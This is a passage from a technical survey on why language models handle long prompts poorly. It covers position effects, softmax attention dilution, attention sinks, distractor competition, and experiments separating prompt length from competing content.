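One explanation starts from the rule that each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works with a simplified transformer in which every layer takes a plain average over all tokens so far. After one layer, each of n tokens contributes 1/n to the last one. After two layers, an early token also reaches the last one through the tokens in between, which have already averaged it in. A late token has fewer such routes. With H layers, the contribution of token i is approximately

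$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\left(\ln (n/i)\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

In a three-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt, token 10 contributes over 40 times as much as token 500. Real transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps its own information. The start and the very end of the prompt therefore have strong influence, and the middle has little. Chowdhury found this U-shaped pattern in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks.

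The calculation explains the advantage of the start better than that of the end. Residual connections protect the final token, which normally belongs to the question or the instructions, but not a whole passage before it. Training also moves the attention weights far from plain averages. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 in three sizes. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the U-shape, but the 7-billion one favoured only the end of the prompt, so the advantage the design gives the start did not survive its training.

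Flan-UL2 offers a partial test of this explanation because its encoder lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when prompts stayed within the 2,048-token length used in its training, though the U-shape appeared in longer prompts. This fits the explanation, but Flan-UL2 differs from the other models in more than reading direction.

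A language model attends only to earlier text, so it processes the passages without seeing a question placed after them. Liu and colleagues therefore tried putting the question both before and after the material. All the models became almost perfect at looking up random strings, but their results on the Wikipedia passages hardly changed, with a slight gain when the passage containing the answer came first and slight losses elsewhere. Rationales are more like passages than random strings, so repeating the new problem above a list of rationales may do little.

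Position encodings seem to matter less. Chowdhury's untrained networks had the same U-shape with and without rotary position embedding. MPT-30B, one of the models in the 2023 test, also had a dip, although it uses a different scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Encodings may matter more once a prompt exceeds the training length, which is where Flan-UL2's dip appeared.

A third possible cause is the text on which models train. Instruction-tuning examples often begin with the instruction, which might teach a model to favour the start of the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after instruction tuning and found a U-shaped accuracy curve both times. The gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 after, so tuning, if anything, reduced the effect.

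Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, could still produce the U-shape, where a model uses the start and end of a prompt better than the middle. Predicting the next word often depends on the last few sentences and sometimes on something far back. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to test whether such a mixture is enough to produce the U-shape. The models saw lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first items, while those trained to repeat only the last one to seven items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed the U-shape. The larger Llama 3.2 model, with about a billion parameters, recalled nearly everything but started its answers from both ends of the list.

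The second task directly rewards recall of the end, which largely explains the advantage there. The first task treats all 64 positions equally, so the advantage of the start must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other designs on that task. A recurrent network, an older type that reads one token at a time, showed a strong advantage for the start, while T5, which reads in both directions, showed no advantage for any position. They also found attention heads in the usual transformers that give most of their weight to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Disrupting the layers with such heads removed the early advantage and lowered recall of the whole list, but did not significantly change recall of the last few items.

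In these results, the causes seem to work together. Backward reading favours the start, and training strengthens or weakens that preference depending on what the model has to recall. The evidence comes from lists of nouns and symbols and from small networks, so it shows that this combination can produce the U-shape, but not how much each cause contributes in a model like GPT-5.2.

### When early and late items compete

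Finding an item becomes harder when the prompt contains several versions of it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on a sequence that assigned a value to each of 46 categories and then kept replacing it. "Visual art" might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The longest prompts held 300 values per category, or 13,800 pairs in all. The models had to give either the first value of a category or its latest.

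With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both the first and the latest value. With 300, they recalled the first value 25% of the time and the latest 3%. Every model did better overall on first values. Of the wrong answers about the latest value, 56% were other values from the same category, while about half of the wrong answers about the first value contained no value at all.

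Larger models were clearly better at recalling first values, and size explained about half of the variation between models. It explained only 6% for latest values. Reasoning models showed the same split, most strikingly OpenAI's o1, which ranked first on first values and 35th on latest ones. The gap is not inevitable, however. On a score that combines all sequence lengths, Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both questions, while GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high on first values. (One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, recalled 0% of first values with three per category and 76% with 300, so the scores of the smallest models may partly reflect how they formatted their answers.)

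The 2023 experiment found good recall of final passages, but its task was different. Here, all 46 first values are together at the beginning, which makes them easy to identify. To report the latest value, a model has to check that no later one replaces it, and it can confuse that value with 299 others. Chattaraj and Raj therefore measured confusion between similar items more than the effect of position alone. The result matters most for agent memories that keep both an old lesson and its correction. Putting the correction later in the prompt, in chronological order, does not ensure that the model follows it.

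### Distance between the examples and the answer

A rationale the model writes itself can also separate the examples from the answer. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2025) tested 16 models on nine benchmarks in which a few input-output pairs illustrate a hidden rule. In one, the output is whatever follows the first zero in a list of numbers. On average, the models scored 5.1 points higher when they answered directly than when they wrote a rationale first. On MiniARC, a set of small grid puzzles, they scored 17.1% without a rationale and 10.4% with one. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap widened as that number rose from 3 to 15.

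The demonstrations contained no rationales, so the rationale a model wrote came between them and its answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues thought this distance might be causing the harm, and tested the idea by having six models produce filler before answering. The models recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets of about 150 tokens each, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The filler ranged from 150 to 1,200 tokens, while the models' real rationales typically took 150 to 500. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew, except with the countdown on COGS, a benchmark of translating sentences into a formal notation, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

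Eight sonnets hurt more than one, which would not be explained by other reasons that reciting poetry in the middle of a puzzle might hurt. In a second experiment, the researchers collected the models' real rationales, removed the final answers and put the rationales before the demonstrations. The models then answered directly, with nothing between the examples and the answer. Their accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary rationales.

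Distance cannot fully explain the harm. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. Rationales placed at the front still gave worse results than no rationales. The reasoning itself must therefore have done some harm, and Zheng and colleagues found that models often wrote down the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a benchmark of invented words, models correctly stated and applied the rule for only 5.3% of problems, yet 16.7% of their answers after a rationale were right. Many correct answers apparently came directly from the examples, despite the rationale. Faulty rationales also make the second experiment harder to interpret, because moving one to the front may weaken its influence as well as remove the distance.

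Reasoning models put far more text between the examples and the answer. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of extra tokens and averaged 26.8% on three of these benchmarks, about the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 scored by answering directly. R1 may have kept its accuracy because a long trace lets a model test and revise its rule. A trace can also restate a useful step from the prompt, which brings that step closer to the answer. For retrieved rationales, distance may matter less if the model first writes down the method it intends to use.

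### Ordering a list by similarity score

Retrieval programs commonly paste the highest-scoring item first. With ten thinking traces of 5,000 tokens each, the top item begins 50,000 tokens before the question and the tenth ends right beside it. If the U-shape holds, the model uses the highest- and lowest-scoring rationales best and those in between less well. Raising k from 5 to 20 also moves the fifth rationale away from the question, because fifteen lower-scoring ones now come between them.

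Putting the best rationale last keeps it beside the question as others are added at the front, and the distance experiments favour this order. However, Bianchi and colleagues saw the highest accuracy with short passages in the starting position, which favours putting the best rationale first. A compromise is to place the two highest-scoring rationales at the two ends and the weakest in the middle. Liu and colleagues recommended moving relevant passages towards the start or shortening the list, since going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 gained their models only 1 to 1.5 points.

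All these arrangements rely on the score reflecting usefulness. In the invented tap problem, ordering by score would probably put the misleading tap rationale in the best position. The order probably matters little for a few distilled rationales and a strong current model, since GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only about two points across positions in a list of 20 passages.

A designer can measure the effect of position in a long list of rationales by using problems that the model solves with one particular rationale and fails without it. The designer adds the other retrieved rationales and tests three versions of the prompt, with the useful rationale first, in the middle and last. Large differences in accuracy between the versions would suggest a position effect, which reordering could reduce. If accuracy drops by the same amount in all three, the added text does harm regardless of where the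 useful rationale is.

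## How attention is divided among more text

Added text can lower accuracy wherever the useful rationale stands, because the softmax function shares a total weight of 1 among all the tokens a head can draw on. Suppose a head gives the relevant item a score of s and gives each of N other items a score exactly d lower. The weight on the relevant item is then

$$w=\frac{\exp(s)}{\exp(s)+N\exp(s-d)}=\frac{1}{1+N\exp(-d)}$$

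The score s cancels, so only the lead d and the number N matter. With a lead of 10, each other item receives about 0.00005 times the weight of the relevant one. Together, 1,000 such items receive 0.045 times its weight, which leaves the relevant item about 0.96 of the total. With 32,000 of them, its share falls to 0.41.

Items that score close to the relevant one take far more attention weight from it than distant items do. A single rival scoring 1 below the relevant item leaves it a weight of 0.73, even if the prompt contains nothing else. Three such rivals leave it 0.48, and ten leave it 0.21. One rival scoring 1 below takes as much weight as about 8,100 items scoring 10 below. In this simple setting, a second rationale that resembles the useful one could therefore do more damage than thousands of tokens of unrelated text.

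Keeping the weight at one half requires N·exp(−d) to equal 1, so the lead d has to be ln N. That is 6.9 for 1,000 other items, 10.4 for 32,000 and 13.8 for a million. Each doubling of the text adds only 0.69 to the required lead, but the softmax function does not increase the lead to match. The lead depends on parameters that training has already fixed. Engineers can enlarge it by multiplying all the scores by a factor above 1, which sharpens the attention by shifting more of the weight to the highest-scoring items.

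Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested this on a 345-million-parameter transformer they had trained on stretches of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, its attention was about as spread out as an even split over 85 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, it resembled an even split over about 1,200, and the model's success at finding one planted item fell from 100% to 1%. The researchers then sharpened the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length and reaches about 1.2 at 64,000 tokens. This restored success to 100% without retraining. On a harder version with several planted keys, success rose from 0 to 83%, though it was 48% at 128,000 tokens.

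### Heads, layers and attention sinks

The sum above describes one head, but a large model has hundreds, and most of them do not search the whole prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small number of "retrieval heads" in each of four model families, which look up the requested information and carry it to the output. Switching off other heads chosen at random did not affect the models' ability to find a planted sentence. *DySCO* (2026) puts retrieval heads at less than 5% of the total. The rest mainly process nearby text, according to *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), so 20,000 tokens of rationales far from the question should change their output little. An average over all heads can therefore hide a large fall in the retrieval heads.

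The first test for retrieval heads looked for heads that copy tokens from the prompt into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this test may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Using a rationale probably depends on those heads more than finding a planted sentence does, because the model has to apply the rationale's method to different numbers. Heads also differ in how much their attention needs sharpening as a prompt grows, so *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets the amount separately for each head.

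Attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink, as in the small models that Salvatore and colleagues trained. Every later token can attend to the first token, whose vector does not depend on the rest of the prompt because it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that this makes the first token a natural place for surplus weight, and that sinks may even help by slowing the rate at which the tokens' vectors become alike.

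Researchers still disagree about why sinks form. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve tasks in which a model must act only when a trigger token appears, while a variant whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve them without one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) rejects softmax as the cause and traces sinks to one layer that greatly enlarges the first token's vector and makes it nearly identical for every input. Both accounts could be right, since the first explains why a network would have sinks and the second describes how a trained network produces them.

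A sink adds a term to the denominator that stays the same size as the prompt grows. If the sink has the same score as the relevant item in the first example, the weight on that item is 0.49 with 1,000 other items and 0.29 with 32,000, compared with 0.96 and 0.41 without a sink. The weight starts lower but falls less steeply. Removing the sink would raise all the other weights in the same proportion, so the relevant item's weight relative to the filler would not change. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) therefore treats a smaller sink and an even reading of the whole window as separate claims that need separate measurements.

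### The strongest of many distractors

The other items' scores vary, unlike in the first sum, so each added item is another chance for one to score unusually high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They assume that one decisive item scores at most γ above the average score of the distractors, the items that do not help. They also assume that the scores of the N distractors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Finally, they assume that if the decisive item's weight falls below a threshold, the model does no better than some base accuracy a₀, such as its accuracy when guessing.

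Take a threshold of one half. If any distractor outscores the decisive item, the decisive item's weight must be below one half. The chance that a given distractor stays below it is at most Φ(γ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed score lies less than x standard deviations above its average. All N must stay below, and they are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Accuracy is therefore at most

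$$A_N \le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

Other thresholds add a constant to the lead. With a lead of three standard deviations, a single distractor outscores the decisive item about once in 740 tries. The chance that no distractor outscores it is 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. If the lead stays fixed, the bound falls towards the base accuracy as distractors are added. To prevent this, the lead has to grow with the number of distractors N, roughly as σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 distractors and 5.3 for a million.

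This required lead grows more slowly than the ln N of the first calculation, but it is only a minimum, because the proof counts only the strongest distractor and ignores the combined weight of the others. If σ is 1 and the softmax uses unscaled scores, a weight of one half against 1,000 distractors with normally distributed scores requires a lead of about 7.4, twice the theorem's minimum.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why theories disagree about how fast the sharpening factor must grow. For each distance t below the top score, they count the tokens within that distance, including the top one, and divide the logarithm of the count by t. The largest result sets the scale at which softmax shifts from spreading its weight to concentrating it. Suppose ten tokens lie within 1 point of the top and 32,000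 within 10 points. The results are ln 10 / 1 = 2.3 and ln 32,000 / 10 = 1.04, so the ten closest tokens set the scale. A factor of 1.04 would give the top token a weight of roughly 0.2, and a factor of 2.3 would give it just over one half.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) shows that the scaling factor grows as the square root of ln N when scores are normally distributed, and as ln N when the tokens have simple geometric arrangements. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), the factor has to grow as a power of N under another geometry. Hayase and Karakida's measurements on real models did not consistently match any one of these rates. For Qwen-7B-Chat, beyond the 8,192 tokens of its training window, the factor grew as ln N raised to a power of about 1.7 to 2.3. For a small GPT model with at most 1,024 tokens, the power was between 0.5 and 0.7.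 Prompt length alone is therefore not enough to work out the lead a model needs.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested their argument in several ways, with mixed results. In the first test, GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage from a novel that also contained decoys, sentences of the same form with different values. It was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys. But the drop was only two answers, and accuracy then stayed level, whereas the theorem implies that with a fixed lead it should keep falling towards the base rate.

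They also examined attention inside two open models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Each prompt contained a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. Attention to those sentences did not follow a normal distribution in either model. In Llama 3, the highest standardized score averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 for N = 20, 50 and 100 sentences, within 7% of √(2 ln N). But that formula overestimates the maximum for small N. The largest of 100 independent normal scores averages only about 2.5, so very high distractor scores were somewhat more common than the theorem assumes. In Gemma 3 the average was 4.18 with 50 sentences, far above the predicted 2.80.

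Gemma 3 still found the code in every trial, even with 400 generic sentences. Its accuracy fell only when decoy sentences repeated the wording of the relevant one with a different number. Among 50 sentences, accuracy was 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five, in 15 trials each. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that N should count only effective distractors, those that score close to the relevant item. But the decoys may have made the question unanswerable. If the sentences differ only in the number, the model can't tell which is correct, and guessing would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time with one, two and five decoys.

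A fairer test kept the prompt at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and gave each record a different person's name. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, but scored 88.9% and 96.7%, respectively, when all the records followed the same template. Claude got four of 36 answers wrong, not counting the roughly one third of its calls that failed.

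In the last test, GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each needed two documents, in prompts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 68% up to 32,000 tokens and was 57% at 512,000. The researchers then shortened the prompts to 16 documents chosen by keyword search. At 512,000 tokens, on the questions where the search kept both necessary documents, accuracy was 71% with the shortened prompt and 60% with the full one. But the search lost a necessary document for 21 of the 100 questions, so the net gain was only two points. Keeping 192 documents raised the gain to seven points, which was borderline statistically significant. The theorem predicts this trade-off, but so would any explanation in which unnecessary text does harm.

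### Retrieval inside a million-token prompt

The most direct evidence for dilution in very long prompts comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* by Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026). They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of short documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. Each document's tokens attend only to that document, while the question's tokens attend to all of them. Training used 256 documents per prompt, and tests used 500 to 10,000. Most questions had 24 close matches in the collection.

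The table shows the percentage of 400 questions from MS MARCO, a set of web searches, for which each system ranked the right document first. The dense retriever is an encoder, the kind used in top-k retrieval, built from the same base model. It scores each document separately, so no softmax divides attention among them. The last row instead gives the right document's share of the output of layer 19, where BlockSearch commits to the first digit of its answer.

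| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate tokens | 47,000 | 95,000 | 237,000 | 474,000 | 948,000 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| With a learned sink | 96.5 | 75.2 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| With sharpening by ln N | 95.5 | 74.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| With only 256 documents kept | 96.0 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
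| Gemini 3 Flash, no special training | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |
| Right document's share of layer 19 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The dense retriever also lost most of its accuracy, so much of the decline reflects a harder task, with more near-misses to confuse any method. BlockSearch matched the dense retriever up to 1,000 documents. Gemini's decline stayed within about four points of the dense retriever's, which gives little sign of a separate problem with attention. The two causes are easier to separate on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, because with 10,000 documents the dense retriever still ranked a right document first for 79.5% of questions, while BlockSearch did so for 0.5%.

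Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the gap to softmax dilution. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the total size of layer 19's output shrank by only about a third, but the right document's share of it fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as content from wrong documents replaced it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the heads' combined scores did so for 6%. By 10,000 documents, most of the signal in individual heads was gone too.

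Their appendix shows that the growth in the number of documents explains only part of the drop in attention. In the six heads of layer 19 that do the retrieving, the weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.002. In the first calculation, the odds (the weight on the relevant item divided by the weight on everything else) are exp(d)/N, so twenty times as many documents should cut the odds by a factor of 20 and leave a weight of about 0.2. The odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800. On a natural-log scale, that is a fall of 7.94, of which growth in the collection explains 3.00 and a shrinking lead, d, explains the other 4.94.

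The right document's lead probably shrank because of changes in earlier layers. Tokens in each document attend only to that document, so the right document's keys stay nearly the same however many others are present. The question's query vector must have changed instead. Earlier layers build that vector from the text they attend to, so if they mix in wrong documents, layer 19 has a worse query to match against the keys. A fall in attention weight at one layer can therefore reduce the lead at the next, which the one-head sum leaves out.

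The results of the remedies fit this account. A learned sink barely helped, because it multiplies all of a head's weights by the same number, which doesn't change their ratios. Sharpening by a factor of c·ln N worked much better. If the lead d is fixed, this makes the weight on the right document 1/(1 + N^(1−cd)), which no longer falls with N once cd exceeds 1. But the weight was still only 0.02 with 10,000 documents, because d did not stay fixed.

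The third remedy was document-level sparse attention. BlockSearch ranked the documents at layer 16 and let later layers attend only to the top 256, the number it had seen in training. Those 256 included the right document for 96% of questions, though the unmodified model answered almost none correctly at that collection size. Sparse attention brought the score on HotpotQA back up to 78.5%, close to the dense retriever's. On LIMIT, which tests literal matches such as who likes Joshua trees, sharpening and sparse attention together scored 50.1% with 46 documents and 13.5% with 10,000, where the dense retriever scored 2.9%.

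The best version of BlockSearch answered only about a fifth of MS MARCO questions correctly at a million tokens, and its accuracy was still falling. None of the methods did well on the test closest to retrieving rationales, which gives them a mathematics problem and requires them to find others that share its reasoning but are worded differently. Among 3,507 problems, the best version of BlockSearch returned 2.9% of the matching ones in its top five, and the dense retriever returned 5.7%. The study is also better evidence about small models working far beyond their training length than about large models. MSA-4B, a larger model trained on much longer prompts, scored 16.0% on MS MARCO with 10,000 documents, but it also has a form of sparse attention built in, so its size and training may not fully explain the score.

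### What an attention weight can prove

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's final answer since Jain and Wallace (2019) found, in *Attention is not Explanation*, that very different sets of weights could give the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that they are a noisy guide to what matters to the prediction. Naim and Asher (2024) reply in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal case against attention is mistaken. Only part of the weights affects the output, and they found that this part helps determine the prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the early evidence came from classifiers, so it may not carry over fully to models that write text.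 Gollapudi and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by measuring the right document's contribution to the layer's output, which depends on the values as well as the weights.

A high attention weight does not prove that the model used a passage. *Learning What Matters* (2026) gave small models text in which several entries overwrite the same key, so only the last entry is correct. In every example, the blocks of text that received most of the attention included at least one outdated entry. The models needed only about 1.5 of the 32 blocks to answer, but 90% of their attention was spread over 13 to 15.

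A model can answer wrongly even when its attention has found the evidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of one set of cases that the model got wrong, where chance would give 2%. The information had therefore reached the end of the network. With rationales, the equivalent would be a model that reads the right method but follows a different one.

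In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), attention on the evidence predicted losses far better than length did over 126,473 trials. This suggests that low attention contributes to errors, but a difficult question could lower both attention and accuracy. Changing the attention while keeping the prompt the same gives stronger evidence. Sharpening attention restored retrieval in Hu and colleagues' full-attention model, and steering attention towards the middle of a list improved accuracy there in the Qwen3 models described earlier. In both cases, the information was in the prompt, and the distribution of attention was at least part of the reason the model failed to use it.

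Keeping attention concentrated as the text grows is not enough to keep a model accurate. Hu and colleagues also tested Native Sparse Attention, a design that limits how many blocks of text each token can draw on. Its attention was almost as concentrated at 64,000 tokens as at 8,000, yet its success rate at finding one item fell from 89% to 25% by 32,000. The design kept choosing the wrong blocks, and it ranked the block with the evidence first for 29% of prompts at 8,000 tokens and 10% at 64,000.

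When a prompt full of rationales fails on an open model, a useful check is to increase the retrieval heads' attention to the rationale known to help and run the question again. If the answer becomes correct, too little attention was probably part of the cause. If attention to that rationale was already high, or increasing it changes nothing, the model is more likely misapplying the method. Users of closed models cannot see or change attention weights, so they can only rerun the question with the useful rationale alone.

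## Length or competing content: which does the harm

Each rationale added to a prompt makes it longer and also adds text that resembles the useful rationale, so either could cause a fall in accuracy. If length is the cause, shortening the prompt helps whatever it contains. If competing text is the cause, even a short prompt can lower accuracy when its rationales resemble the useful one, while a long prompt of unrelated material is fairly safe.

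### The decline in Chroma's tests

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all of them became less reliable as the input grew. A Hacker News user had coined the term about a month earlier, in June 2025, to describe long sessions with Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025). Chroma sold retrieval software, so it had a commercial interest in finding that long prompts work badly. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

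Most of the experiments hid one sentence in a long series of essays or scientific papers and tested the model with a question that only this sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the hidden sentence was to write every week. The sentence and the question stayed the same while the amount of text around the sentence varied. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 Wikipedia experiment.

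The researchers then added near-misses, passages that resembled the answer but were wrong, such as the best advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the prompt got longer. When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

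In another experiment, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the original, which had the same sentences and length, so length can't be the whole explanation for the harm. The report does not explain this result, which is the opposite of its suggestion that a hidden sentence might stand out more in coherent text.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about old conversations. Models answered them much better from about 300 tokens of relevant passages than from the full histories of about 113,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history lacked the dates it needed, although they were there. The full histories were longer and contained passages that seemed relevant, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations either.

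### The case for length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length does harm by itself. They split each problem into a question and all the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence first, then unrelated essays, then the question. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

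To check that the models could find the evidence, the researchers asked them in a separate run to recite it and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it. Yet its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the padding.

Successful recitation shows that the model could find the evidence when told to look for it, but not that it did so while solving the problem. The MMLU prompt asked for the number of the correct option straight away, so the model could not restate the evidence first. Recitation was not always perfect either, as Mistral-7B's success at reciting MMLU problems fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

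Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction while keeping the length. They replaced the essays with whitespace, then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence was next to the question. Finally, they masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of padding. The first number in each cell is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second is for Mistral-7B.

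| Padding | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 / 66.0 | 12.3 / 34.2 | 24.2 / 20.3 | 47.6 / 34.8 |
| Whitespace between them | 48.0 / 28.0 | 7.0 / 30.0 | 20.2 / 14.0 | 31.7 / 11.0 |
| Whitespace before both | 20.0 / 17.0 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 19.4 / 10.1 | 18.3 / 9.8 |
| Masked tokens between them | 50.0 / 34.0 | 19.6 / 15.1 | 21.1 / 11.8 | 50.0 / 7.9 |

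Losses remained in every row. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

In the third row of the table, the whitespace comes first, so the evidence and the question are as far apart as in the short prompt. Both models use rotary position embedding, which depends only on distance, so position should not affect the attention scores between the two. The remaining loss must come from the spaces themselves or from the greater distance to the start of the prompt, where attention sinks form. The second and third rows together show that the distance between the evidence and the question mattered a good deal for Llama's variable sums (48 points against 20) and hardly at all for its MMLU score.

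The paper's summary gives drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but the large drops are less general than it suggests. Only the two small open models received the essays. The three closed models received whitespace, and two of them held up well. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and nothing on variable sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost less than 4 on the rest. Claude's figures include a loss of 67.6 points on MMLU, but they are hard to trust because its rows for two tasks are identical. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

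One remedy is recitation, in which a first prompt asks the model to copy out the relevant passages word for word. A second prompt contains only those passages and the question, so the model solves a short problem. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a set of long-prompt tests. Its largest gain was on the harder task at 32,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4%. It gained 2 points on that task at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 at 128,000, so the benefit did not grow steadily with length.

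Recitation depends on the model copying the right passages, and Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because copying failures made their results worse. Recitation's success doesn't favour length over competing content as the explanation, because the second prompt is shorter and also contains less competing text.

### Competing statements at equal length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, published in November 2026, Yinuo Liu argues the opposite. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. One version of the prompt had no other text. A neutral version added random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. A competing version added statements of the same form, with keys drawn at random from 51 nouns, and a masked version added filler hidden from attention. The three padded versions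 were the same length and had the relevant statement in the same position.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, neutral text had almost no effect, with accuracy between 0.96 and 0.99 at 32,000 tokens, depending on the filler. Competing statements reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, competing statements typically made the correct number about 117 times less probable than in the short prompt, while neutral text changed its probability by less than 1%.

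Most of this damage came from statements that gave the river a second code, which occurred because the nouns were drawn at random. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models' accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 with no such statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. The damage grew with the number of these rival statements. Yinuo Liu measures it in nats, the natural logarithm of how many times less probable the right answer became, so a loss of 0.69 nats means the probability halved. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 nats with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

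A rival code makes the question unanswerable, as Ghaffari and colleagues' decoys may have done. With one rival, a model that split the probability evenly would lose 0.69 nats. A model that picked one of the two codes at random and gave it 90% would lose 1.20 nats on average, close to the 1.37 that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost. At 32,000 tokens, the average prompt contained about 50 rivals, so even a perfect reader could only guess among about 51 codes. The drop to between 0.11 and 0.21 therefore reflects contradictions in the prompt as much as any weakness in finding evidence.

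Statements that shared only the form did much less harm. Yinuo Liu also inserted up to five statements that never used the queried noun, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the loss. This result covers only short prompts, because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

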